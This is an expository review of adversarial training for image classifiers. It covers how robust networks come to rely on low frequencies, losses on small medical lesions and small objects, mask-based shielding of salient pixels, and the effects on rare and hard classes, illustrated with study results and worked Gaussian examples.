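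Training a network behind a filter that blocked high frequencies also produced much of this pattern, without a robustness objective. Compared with an ordinary network from the same study, the filtered network was more accurate under glass blur (87.7% versus 56.8%) but less accurate in fog (81.9% versus 90.0%) and at reduced contrast (69.2% versus 82.3%).

Another experiment did not fit the explanation. The researchers trained a network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at each frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. The researchers suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because low frequencies hold most of an image. Matching fog's average spectrum also does not reproduce how real fog changes a particular picture.

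A network can become more robust to noise without becoming less accurate on foggy images. AutoAugment, which trains networks on varied image transformations, raised average accuracy on the benchmark from 77% to 86%. It reached about 95% on both fog and contrast, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast transformations. These results cover only damaged images, so they do not show that AutoAugment protects against attacks.

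### Measuring and changing a network's reliance

A network's sensitivity can also be calculated from the gradient of its loss, which shows how much slightly brightening each pixel would change the loss. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) proves that the Fourier transform of this gradient gives the loss's sensitivity to each frequency, then calculates each frequency band's share of the total sensitivity.

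Ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 were most sensitive to high frequencies, those trained on house numbers to low ones, and those trained on ImageNet to a wide range with a peak in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. When Krishnamachari and colleagues removed all frequencies above five cycles from the CIFAR-10 test images, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 18.6%, while the adversarially trained network's fell only from 81.6% to 67.5%.

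They also trained networks to be sensitive to low frequencies by adding a penalty to the loss for sensitivity to higher ones. On photographs from 25 ImageNet classes, this did not have the same effect as adversarial training:

| Training | Clean | Fog | Reduced contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
| Penalty on sensitivity to higher frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |

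The penalized network relied on low frequencies but did no worse than the ordinary one in fog and better at reduced contrast. Low-frequency reliance therefore cannot fully explain why adversarial training does so badly under these conditions. Another possible reason, which these experiments do not test, is that adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to small differences between images, and lowering the contrast shrinks every difference, whatever its frequency. In the four-pixel example, cutting the contrast to a tenth would reduce the broad wave from 0.2 to 0.02, which is within the budget of 0.031.

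Chan, Ong and Tan (2022), in *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, found some support for the original explanation by adding a similar penalty to a weak form of adversarial training that uses single-step attacks. Pushing the network toward low frequencies raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 69.4% to 76.6% but lowered it in fog from 63.0% to 56.6%. Pushing it toward high frequencies lowered accuracy under noise to 62.9% and raised it in fog to 67.2%. However, results for this form of training varied by several points between runs.

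The frequencies at which an attack takes effect also depend on the network's architecture. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, with vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and relate the patches to one another. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, removed all frequencies above a limit, and then gradually raised the limit. The convolutional networks' accuracy rose to about 40% as the images became clearer, then fell to zero as the middle and high frequencies of the attack returned. The transformers' accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies. Attacks on adversarially trained convolutional networks also took effect at low and middle frequencies.

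Transformers do not always rely on low frequencies. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that a transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. The two studies used different measures and image sizes, so their results are hard to compare directly.

### Whether ignoring fine detail makes a network robust

Chen and colleagues suggest that filtering out middle and high frequencies could protect convolutional networks. But they computed their attacks before applying the filter, so the attacks weren't designed to get around it. Yin and colleagues expected such defenses to fail, because an attacker could search for errors at low frequencies instead. Such attacks can work against vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), attacks restricted to low frequencies succeeded 79% of the time and those restricted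 to high frequencies 82%, with the same l-infinity budget of 8/255.

Training a network to rely on low frequencies does not solve the problem either, though it can make adversarial training work better. When Chan and colleagues added their low-frequency penalty to ordinary training on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed at 93.1% and accuracy under a multi-step attack stayed at zero. Single-step adversarial training alone gave 85.1% accuracy under single-step attacks but only 0.01% under multi-step ones. Adding the penalty to it raised multi-step accuracy to 46.3%.

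The bias they added to ordinary training was mild, so a stronger one might have done more. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this using networks trained to make their internal activity resemble that of the human visual cortex. These brain-guided networks were harder to attack than ordinary ones, especially when the guidance came from later stages of visual processing.

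The researchers estimated how much each network relied on different frequencies from where attacks on it concentrated their energy. Networks that relied more on frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image tended to be more robust (rank correlation 0.87), and the correlation was stronger for a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles (0.98). Networks that relied more on the highest band, from 56 to 112 cycles, tended to be less robust (−0.81).

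To test whether these differences caused the robustness, the researchers trained new networks with 30% or 50% of the training images altered. They altered each image by randomizing the phases of all frequencies outside a chosen band. This moves the stripes without changing their strength, so only the chosen band still shows the objects' structure.

Pushing networks toward the middle band made them less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98, while pushing them toward low frequencies made them slightly more robust. In a separate comparison with closely matched training, one network shifted toward low frequencies about twice as far as the brain-guided networks had, and another shifted up to four times as far. The first was no more robust than any of the seven brain-guided networks. The second only equaled one of them, which had barely shifted toward low frequencies itself.

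This is strong evidence that the brain-guided networks did not get most of their robustness from relying on low frequencies. It is weaker evidence about adversarial training, which Shao and colleagues did not test. They also used only one small architecture and 50 ImageNet classes, and changed the networks' reliance on low frequencies only through the training images. They note that earlier work improved robustness by placing a fixed low-frequency filter in front of a network. But such a filter also changes the gradients that attacks follow, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the change in frequencies.

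Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a similar mismatch in their internal features. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained a simple classifier on features from a diffusion model that had not been adversarially trained. Like robust networks, this classifier had low sensitivity to high frequencies, and it withstood small perturbations better than an ordinary network. But it still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

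Some methods that hide fine detail early in training improve robustness, but hiding it may not be the main reason they work. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, 2025) imitated the development of human sight by starting training with blurred, low-contrast images in muted colors and gradually improving them. Their networks withstood attacks and image damage better than ordinary ones. One version also raised clean accuracy from 62.99% to 65.03% on a collection of 1.5 million images.

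Lu and colleagues then tested the three changes separately, using pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an airplane with elephant skin. An ordinary network had a shape bias of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean more decisions based on shape. Developing sharpness alone raised it to 0.41, developing contrast sensitivity alone to 0.73, and all three changes together to 0.85. Learning to do without faint patterns therefore raised shape bias much more than learning to do without fine ones. But shape bias does not measure resistance to attacks, so these results are only indirect evidence about robustness.

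Robust networks often ignore fine detail, but this alone does not make them robust. They most likely lose much of the detail because robust training makes a network less sensitive to small changes in general, and fine detail is usually faint. A network that only stops using fine detail can remain very sensitive to small changes in broad patterns, and an attack can use those instead.

### Tasks that depend on fine detail

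How much accuracy a network loses by ignoring fine detail depends on the task. When Krishnamachari and colleagues trained networks to rely on low frequencies, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 62.5% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Accuracy hardly changed on images of house numbers, where ordinary networks already scored about 96%, or on the 25 ImageNet classes.

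The ImageNet network could still use some fine detail, so its result does not show that networks can classify large photographs without it. The researchers defined "low" frequencies as those up to a sixth of the image's width in pixels, which is about 5 cycles across a CIFAR image but 37 across an ImageNet photograph. The 37-cycle limit allows patterns finer than any that a CIFAR image can hold. A penalty that spread the network's sensitivity evenly across frequencies raised clean accuracy from 84.6% to 88.5%, so using a wider range of frequencies helped.

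Whether a feature counts as fine detail also depends on how large the object appears. A car that fills the frame has a broad outline, but the outline of a distant car covers only a few pixels and consists mostly of high frequencies. A network that ignores fine detail is therefore likely to do worse at detecting small objects and reading small print. It is also likely to do worse when classes differ mainly in surface texture, such as when telling apart similar fabrics or recognizing disease in a medical scan.

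## Small lesions in medical images

Nodules in chest X-rays are small and often faint, so adversarial training could teach a model to ignore them. Khakzar and colleagues found that their network became worse at locating nodules after adversarial training, but this result has several possible explanations. Other studies of medical images found that accuracy fell on some tasks but not on others.

### The nodule experiment

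The dataset contained 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Its labels recorded which of fourteen diseases appeared in each image, but not where. In 880 of the 25,596 test images, boxes also marked the position of at least one of eight diseases.

Khakzar and colleagues started from DenseNet-121, a standard network whose layers gradually reduce an image to a coarse grid. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the final grid has 7 × 7 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels, which is too coarse to show where a nodule is. They removed the last two of the network's four main blocks, leaving a grid of 28 × 28 cells, each covering 8 × 8 pixels. This shortened network located nodules better than an earlier network trained on most of the boxes.

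They first trained the network normally until it converged, then continued training with single-step attacks on half of the images in each epoch, using an l-infinity budget of 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

To find out which part of an X-ray had led to a diagnosis, the researchers used class activation maps. The network's last layer produces many grids of numbers, and each grid Aₖ records how strongly one learned pattern appears in each cell. The network also has a weight w for every combination of pattern and disease. The map for disease d adds up the weighted grids:

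$$M_d(i,j)=\sum_k w_{k,d}\,A_k(i,j)$$

The network's score for the disease is the average of this map over all cells, plus a constant, so the cells with the highest values contributed most to the diagnosis.

The researchers enlarged each map to the size of the image, kept the pixels above a threshold, and compared the resulting region H with the box B. Their measure was intersection over union, the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together:

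$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|H\cap B|}{|H\cup B|}$$

Suppose the box is 20 × 20 pixels and the region is the same size but five pixels too far right and five too low. They share 15 × 15 = 225 pixels and together cover 575, so the IoU is 0.39. If both were 100 × 100 pixels, the same displacement would give an IoU of 0.82. The researchers counted a disease as correctly located if the IoU exceeded a cutoff, and repeated the count for several cutoffs.

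The robust network was more accurate than the ordinary one at locating an enlarged heart, pneumonia and infiltration, and less accurate at locating nodules. For the other four diseases its accuracy was similar or slightly higher. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no number for the drop on nodules.

Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output. The test measured where these maps were highest, not whether the network could still detect a nodule, and it covered only one budget. Khakzar and colleagues remark that larger budgets steer the network toward the most salient feature of an image. If so, the network might miss a small nodule in a patient who also has an enlarged heart. But they base this remark on how the saliency maps look. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), Margeloiu, Simidjievski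 and colleagues studied such maps for images of skin lesions. Adversarial training made the maps sharper, but they varied greatly with the budget, and some highlighted hairs or dark regions of the photograph. A change in a saliency map is therefore weak evidence of a change in what a network can detect.

### Other explanations for the nodule result

The researchers made the robust network by training the ordinary one further. They did not report a network that received the same extra training without attacks, so some of the changes, good or bad, may have come from the extra training alone.

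The drop may also come from how they measured localization. As the worked example shows, an error of a few pixels matters much more for a small box. *Sensitivity of Average Precision to Bounding Box Perturbations* (Borji, 2022) measured this effect with object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in photographs. Shifting the boxes by one pixel cut the detectors' score by 8.4% overall and by 23.1% for small objects. Heat maps from ordinary networks locate small findings in chest X-rays poorly, partly because the highlighted regions tend to be too large. If adversarial training slightly broadens or shifts the maps, the localization score for nodules could fall even though the network still detects them as well as before.

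Chance is another possibility. With 880 images spread over eight diseases, each disease had only about a hundred test images.

Rarity is a less likely cause. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2020), the robust network located pneumonia better than the ordinary one did, although only 1,431 images in the same collection, or 1.3%, had pneumonia.

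If adversarial training did make the network ignore nodules, their faintness seems a better explanation than their size, because an l-infinity budget limits the contrast that an attack can erase, not the area. The two properties are hard to separate in an X-ray, because a small nodule is also thin, so the beam passes through less extra tissue and the nodule casts a fainter shadow. But the budget in this experiment could make images with and without a nodule look the same only if the nodule's contrast was below 0.01, or 1% of the brightness range. A nodule that a radiologist can see probably has more contrast than that, so this budget would weaken the network's reliance on most visible nodules without removing it.

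Size could still matter because the network averages its map. A nodule that fills 4 of the 784 cells raises the average by 0.5% of the value in those cells. An attack that raises every cell by 1% of that value has twice the effect. To match a disease that fills 200 cells, an attack would have to raise every cell by about 26% of that value. To withstand such attacks, the network might learn to rely less on evidence from a few cells, even if the nodule has high contrast. Khakzar and colleagues did not test this.

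Researchers could separate these explanations by adding artificial nodules to healthy X-rays and varying their diameter and contrast independently. They would need an ordinary network, a copy with extra ordinary training, and robust networks with several different budgets, and they would have to train each kind several times. They would also need to measure how often each network reports a nodule and whether the highest point of its map falls on the nodule. The explanations predict different results:

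| Explanation | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| The budget removes faint features | Robust networks miss nodules below a certain contrast, whatever their diameter, and larger budgets raise that contrast |
| Averaging makes small findings easy to outweigh | Robust networks miss small nodules even when their contrast is high |
| The extra training changed the network | The ordinary network with extra training gets worse by the same amount |
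| Overlap scores exaggerate small errors | Robust networks report nodules as often as before and the maps still peak on them, but the IoU falls |
| Chance | Some robust networks locate nodules better than the ordinary one, and others worse |

More than one of these may be true. The original result fits all five.

### Faint patterns in medical images

Mouton and colleagues measured classification accuracy, so their results do not depend on heat maps. Their five datasets included tissue slides, chest X-rays, and CT and ultrasound images.

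To isolate non-robust features, they used the method of Ilyas and colleagues. They altered training images so that an ordinary network classified each one as a randomly chosen class, then trained a new network on the altered images with those false labels. Their attacks used 100 steps and an l-infinity budget of 4/255.

On unaltered images, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy on PathMNIST, the set of tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%. It reached 81.62% at recognizing pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Mouton and colleagues did not report the second version of the experiment, the one that rules out leaking robust features, but a small leak seems unlikely to explain differences this large.

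They then trained networks with TRADES, using the same budget, and compared them with the ordinary networks. The table shows balanced accuracy for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

| Dataset | Training | Ordinary images | Damaged images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
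| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

Across the five datasets, robust training lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 2 to 12 percentage points. It usually raised accuracy on damaged images, by 8 to 33 points, but not for pneumonia. Under a strong attack, the robust networks scored between 57% and 74%, while the ordinary ones scored almost zero.

The gains on damaged images may overstate the benefit of robust training. The researchers damaged the images artificially and did not test images from other hospitals. They also did not train the ordinary networks on similar damage, which might have produced some of the same gains with less loss of accuracy.

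This is good evidence that robust training makes networks ignore faint patterns that help with diagnosis, but it shows little about small lesions. The images were 32 × 32 pixels. At that size, one pixel of a chest X-ray covers more than a centimeter of the patient, so a nodule, by definition no more than three centimeters across, would be at most two or three pixels wide. The useful patterns may also have nothing to do with disease. A trace left by a particular scanner or staining method would count as useful if it happened to be more common in images with one diagnosis.

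### Studies that found little or no loss

In the published version of their paper, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial training need not reduce diagnostic accuracy if there is enough data and the network uses dual batch normalization. A batch normalization layer rescales each internal feature to a standard average and spread, calculated over a batch of images, and then applies a learned scale and offset. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so a single set of values is a compromise. Dual batch normalization keeps one set for clean images and another for attacked images, but uses the same weights for both in the rest of the network. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on clean and attacked images.

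The researchers tested this on 191,027 chest X-rays, 917 MRI scans of knees and 888 CT scans of lungs. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random image with the disease higher than a random image without it. With one set of normalization values, adversarial training significantly lowered the AUC on the knee and lung scans, and lowered it less on the much larger set of chest X-rays. With two sets of values, the robust network's AUC did not differ significantly from the ordinary network's on any of the three datasets.

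For enlarged hearts, edema (fluid in the lungs) and pneumothorax (air around a lung), the network with one set of values did about as well when trained on 10% of the X-rays as on all of them, while the network with two sets kept improving as it got more X-rays.

In the preprint, Han and colleagues report an AUC on the lung scans of 0.952 for the ordinary network and 0.955 for the robust one with dual batch normalization. On the chest X-rays, the robust network's AUC was 0.055 higher for an enlarged heart but 0.063 lower for pneumonia and 0.074 lower for pneumothorax. They report that none of these differences was significant, but they had only 202 test X-rays and required a p-value below 0.001. Such a test could easily miss a drop of 0.07, which would matter in a hospital. A more convincing test used 22,433 X-rays from another institution. On these, the robust network came close to the ordinary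 one overall but did slightly worse on three of the seven conditions, including enlarged hearts.

Dual batch normalization may also avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness instead of resolving it. Han and colleagues found that the network's internal activity resembled that of an ordinary network when it used the normalization values for clean images, and that of a robust network when it used the values for attacked images. Its accuracy comes from the first setting and its robustness from the second. A hospital would not know in advance which images an attacker had altered, so it could not rely on having both at once.

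The strongest result in favor of the robust networks concerns their saliency maps. Six radiologists rated how well the maps pointed to the disease in 100 images of each type, on a scale from 0 (no connection) to 5 (a clear and unambiguous one):

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial, one set of values | Adversarial, two sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| Knee MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
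| Lung CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The robust networks' maps were much better, but even the best average score was below 3, the score for a definite partial match. These results do not test whether the network can find a small lesion in a large image. For the lung scans, the researchers cut out patches around the tumors and scaled them to 64 × 64 pixels, so the network did not have to search for the tumors.

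In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit for bone fractures, which often appear in X-rays as thin lines. They took networks that others had trained on ImageNet, froze every layer except the last, and trained that layer to recognize fractures. The maps from the robust networks matched the regions a surgeon had marked better than those from the ordinary network. The robust networks were also more accurate on unaltered X-rays (97.6% to 99.2%, compared with 93.5%). However, some of the robust networks had newer and different architectures, so adversarial training may not be what made them better. The result does show that features from robust training on everyday photographs can be fine enough to recognize fractures.

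*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of small, faint targets. A model observer is a program that stands in for human readers when a hospital tests how far it can lower the radiation dose before scans become too poor to use. The study used 30,000 CT images of a plastic block, some containing a cylinder 3 to 7 millimeters wide whose density differed only slightly from its surroundings. Human readers had rated how confident they were that each image contained a cylinder and marked its position, and the model observer, a neural network, learned to reproduce their answers.

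Balli and colleagues then trained the network on an equal mix of clean and attacked images to make it more robust. An attack that searches for the smallest effective change altered the ordinary network's confidence rating in 52% of cases, but the robust network's in only 7%. The combined score for detecting and locating the cylinders did not change significantly, and both networks performed about as well as the human readers.

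So a network can become more robust without losing the ability to find faint objects a few millimeters wide. But the task was much easier than finding nodules. Each image covered only a small area, so even the narrowest cylinder was at least about 15 pixels wide in a 256 × 256 image. The cylinders were uniform, and the plastic around them had no ribs or blood vessels that could be mistaken for a cylinder. The researchers reported scores by radiation dose, not by cylinder width or contrast, so the average could hide a loss confined to the smallest or faintest cylinders. Their images include five widths and two contrasts, so they could check this without collecting new data.

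### Small objects in photographs

Object detection provides more evidence on size, because its benchmarks often report separate scores for small, medium and large objects. The usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that are not there. A detection counts only if its box overlaps the true box enough, so the bias that Borji measured also affects this score.

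Small objects are easier to attack than large ones. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), attacks on older detectors lowered the mAP for small objects by 10% to 20% more than for larger ones. The gap was narrower for newer detectors but still substantial. These results are consistent with the idea that detecting small objects depends on non-robust features, but they come from attacks on existing detectors, so they do not show that adversarial training makes a detector ignore small objects.

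Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, measured how adversarial training affects a detector's accuracy. On PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object, it lowered the detector's mAP on unaltered images from 72.1 to 48.0 and raised its mAP under one published attack from 6.6 to 44.9. On COCO, a harder benchmark with 80 kinds, mAP on unaltered images fell from 39.8 to 27.8 for the same type of detector. Zhang and Wang did not break down these large losses by object size, but they list small objects among the robust detector's typical failures and note that ordinary detectors also have trouble with them.

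Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) report scores by object size in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*. They trained six detectors of increasing capacity on both clean and attacked images, using dual batch normalization, and used only the normalization values for clean images after training. Overall precision on unaltered COCO images rose slightly for all six. For small objects, it rose by 0.3 to 1.9 points for four detectors and fell by 0.6 for the other two. The average gain was smallest for small objects, at about 0.4 points, compared with 0.7 for medium objects and 0.9 for large ones, but these differences are too small and irregular to support a firm conclusion.

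This method also uses a much weaker robustness objective than Zhang and Wang's. Chen and colleagues wanted better accuracy and more resistance to ordinary image damage, and they discarded the part of the network that had adapted to attacks. It is still unclear whether full adversarial training harms detection of small objects more than detection of large ones. Breaking down the scores of Zhang and Wang's detectors by object size would be a simple way to find out.

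### Shielding important regions from perturbation

If adversarial training removes useful features because attacks can alter them, one remedy is to keep the attacks away from those features during training. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, do this with a mask M that is 1 for important pixels and 0 for the rest. At each step, they compute an ordinary attack δ and then apply only the part that falls outside the mask:

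$$\delta' = \delta\cdot(1-M)$$

Experiments on photographs of 200 bird species used masks that people had drawn around the birds. They also tested masks computed by a previously trained robust network, each containing the smallest set of pixels that accounted for half of the gradient's total strength. After training, attacks could change any pixel, including the important ones.

The table compares shielding with standard adversarial training and with "friendly" adversarial training, an earlier method that uses the mildest attacks that still cause an error. All methods used a training budget of 8/255.

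| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 62.1% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Shielded, computed masks | 82.3% | 72.4% | 35.1% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Standard adversarial | 83.9% | 76.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | Shielded, computed masks | 86.1% | 75.7% | 36.5% |
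| Birds, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 34.6% | 22.2% | 4.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Shielded, human masks | 52.3% | 33.7% | 5.0% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Shielded, computed masks | 57.2% | 31.7% | 1.6% |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Friendly adversarial | 53.2% | 35.3% | 5.6% |

Shielding raised clean accuracy in every comparison with standard adversarial training. The gain was largest on the bird images, where telling similar species apart depends on small details. An ordinary network was still far more accurate on those images, at 73.7%. Shielding usually improved accuracy under weak attacks too. Results under the strongest attacks were mixed, and the larger CIFAR-10 network lost nine points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, shielding raised clean accuracy by 5.0 and 6.5 points for the two networks and lowered accuracy under the strongest attack by about 3 and 4 points.

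Redgrave and Czajka argue that weak attacks matter more because people rarely notice them. The 330 people they surveyed recognized more than 80% of the images altered with a budget of 8/255 but missed almost all of those with the smallest changes. The argument is reasonable when a person checks each image, but not for a system that runs unattended.

It is unclear whether the masks helped by protecting the right pixels or simply by weakening the attacks. Redgrave and Czajka did not include random masks of the same size, which would have been a useful control. On the bird images, friendly training, which uses no masks, did better than shielding with human masks, both without attacks and at every attack strength, for both networks tested. Another earlier method limits attacks on the *unimportant* pixels, which is nearly the opposite of shielding. It also improved on standard adversarial training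 for the birds, raising clean accuracy from 34.6% to 46.7%.

The experiments also did not include medical images, where shielding would only partly work. A radiologist can draw a mask around a nodule to shield it, but a healthy X-ray has nothing to mark. During training, an attack could still add a faint false nodule to the healthy image, and the network would learn to ignore it. Without a mask, the attack can also fade the real nodule, so the network can tell it from a false one only if its contrast is above 2ε, twice the attack's budget. With a mask, the real nodule keeps its full contrast, and the limit falls to ε. Shielding could therefore save nodules with a contrast between ε and 2ε, but not fainter ones. An attacker could still fade the saved nodules once the network was in use, because the mask exists only during training.

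## Minority and hard classes

A robustness objective can make a classifier much worse at recognizing a rare class, even if the classifier keeps all its features. Dobriban and colleagues proved this for two normally distributed classes. Under an l2 budget, the best robust classifier is the same as the best classifier for unperturbed data in which the rare class is even rarer.

A class can also lose accuracy because it is hard, meaning easily confused with other classes, even if it is common. Most experiments use datasets with the same number of images in every class, so they provide evidence about hard classes but not rare ones.

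### How a budget magnifies imbalance

Suppose the rare class has its center at μ and the common class at −μ, with a variance of 1 in every direction. If the rare class has a share π of the data, the log-odds against it are

$$q=\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

Classification depends only on an example's position t along the line through the two centers. The best ordinary classifier labels an example "rare" when t is greater than q/(2‖μ‖). When the classes are equally common, q is zero and the boundary lies halfway between the centers. As one class becomes rarer, the boundary moves toward that class's center, because it takes stronger evidence to outweigh the odds against that class.

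An attack with an l2 budget of ε can push every example a distance ε toward the other class. The effect is the same as moving both centers inward by ε. The classes then overlap more, each position is weaker evidence, and the odds count for more. Dobriban and colleagues proved that, for budgets below ‖μ‖, the best robust classifier of any kind follows the ordinary rule with q replaced by

$$q'=\frac{q}{1-\varepsilon/\|\mu\|}$$

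In the paper's example, ‖μ‖ is 1, the budget is 0.5, and the rare class has 20% of the data, so the odds against it are 4 to 1. The budget doubles the log-odds, which turns 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. This puts the boundary where an ordinary classifier would put it if the rare class had only 6% of the data. The boundary moves from 0.69 to 1.39, past the rare class's center at 1, so the classifier now misses most of that class.

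The table extends the example to other budgets. Recall is the share of a class's examples that the classifier recognizes, here on unaltered inputs.

| Budget ε | Effective odds against the rare class | Recall, rare class | Recall, common class | Overall clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 62.1% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.3 to 1 | 53.0% | 97.3% | 88.4% |
| 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 35.0% | 99.1% | 86.3% |
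| 0.75 | 256 to 1 | 3.8% | 100.0% | 80.8% |

At a budget of 0.5, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points, while recall on the rare class falls by 27 points. Balanced accuracy falls from 78.8% to 67.1%.

The rare class gets no protection in return. Under an attack of 0.5, the ordinary classifier recognizes 42% of the rare class, while the robust one recognizes only 19%. Overall robust accuracy still rises, from 79.2% to 81.4%, because the common class gains more than the rare class loses. A classifier that always answered "common" would score 80%.

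Both classifiers here use the same quantity and differ only in where the boundary lies, whereas soft thresholding under an l-infinity budget removes weak features. The shifted boundary is not a failure of training, since no classifier has higher robust accuracy on this data. A larger network or more examples would lead to the same boundary.

Imbalance normally makes classification easier, because a classifier can favor the more common class. With equally common classes, clean accuracy in this example would be 84.1% at every budget in the table. When one class is rare, the ordinary classifier's accuracy rises to 88.8%, but the accuracy of the robust classifier with a budget of 0.75 falls to 80.8%. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that even a slight imbalance can raise the best robust classifier's clean error. If the features are independent, with equal variances and means of equal magnitude,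 an l-infinity budget above half that magnitude is enough to cause this.

### A common class that disappears

Dobriban and colleagues also studied three classes along a line, considering only classifiers that divide the line into at most three intervals. They worked out when the best robust classifier stops predicting the middle class. Its middle interval must be either absent or more than 2ε wide, because an attack could push every example out of a narrower one.

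The middle class's interval therefore vanishes abruptly once the class becomes rare enough. For three classes with centers at −2, 0 and 2, a variance of 1, and a budget of 0.5, their theorem implies that this happens when the middle class's share of the data falls below about 38%. At a 39% share, the best robust classifier recognizes 79% of the middle class on clean inputs, but at 37% it recognizes none, even though the middle class is still the largest of the three.

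At a share of 37%, the best ordinary classifier has a clean accuracy of 78.4% and a robust accuracy of 58.0%. The best robust classifier has a clean accuracy of 61.6% and a robust accuracy of 58.8%. It gains 0.8 points of robust accuracy but loses 16.8 points of clean accuracy, including all accuracy on the middle class.

Real networks probably drop classes less neatly than in this example, because they train on a smooth loss instead of counting errors, and real classes do not lie along a line. But the example shows why equal numbers of training images do not guarantee equal treatment.

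### Hard classes in balanced data

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained the same network on it with and without attacks of the usual l-infinity budget, 8/255, and compared error rates by class.

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
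| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Increase in points | 23.5 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| Error under attack, ordinary training | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Error under attack, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Cats and dogs, already the hardest classes for the ordinary network, lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. But all four classes still had higher accuracy under attack than with ordinary training, unlike the rare class in the Gaussian example.

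Whether adversarial training disproportionately harms hard classes depends partly on whether one measures the absolute or relative increase in error. The error rates on cats and cars both tripled, but the rate on cars started much lower. Xu and colleagues ask whether the wider gap between classes might just be a result of the network's lower overall accuracy. They found a similar pattern with another architecture, on photographs of house numbers, with an l2 budget, and with randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an input. None of these comparisons establishes whether the gap widens because of lower accuracy or because of a specific effect on hard classes.

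To separate the effect of difficulty from that of rarity, Xu and colleagues analyzed a model with two equally common classes, one of which is more spread out and therefore harder. They proved that the best robust linear classifier makes more errors on clean inputs from the hard class than the best ordinary one, and fewer on those from the easy class. For example, suppose the easy class has mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and the hard class has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Requiring robustness to perturbations of up to 1 moves the best boundary from −0.34 to 0.24, toward the hard class. On clean inputs, the hard class's error rises from 12.1% to 18.9% and the easy class's falls from 4.8% to 1.3%, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%.

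A robustness objective can favor easy classes without a large drop in average accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy on the easy classes also fell. The measured gap probably combines a general loss of accuracy with a shift of the decision boundaries against hard classes, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

The same classes tend to be hard for very different networks. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, compared how far each class's accuracy was from the network's average across a range of architectures. The patterns were nearly the same on CIFAR-10, with a cosine similarity above 0.93 (1 would mean identical patterns up to scale). Changing the optimizer or the learning rate also made little difference, which suggests that the cause is in the data. The networks mostly confused cats with dogs, about equally in both directions.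 On CIFAR-100, which groups its hundred classes into twenty families such as people and reptiles, most mistakes stayed within a family.

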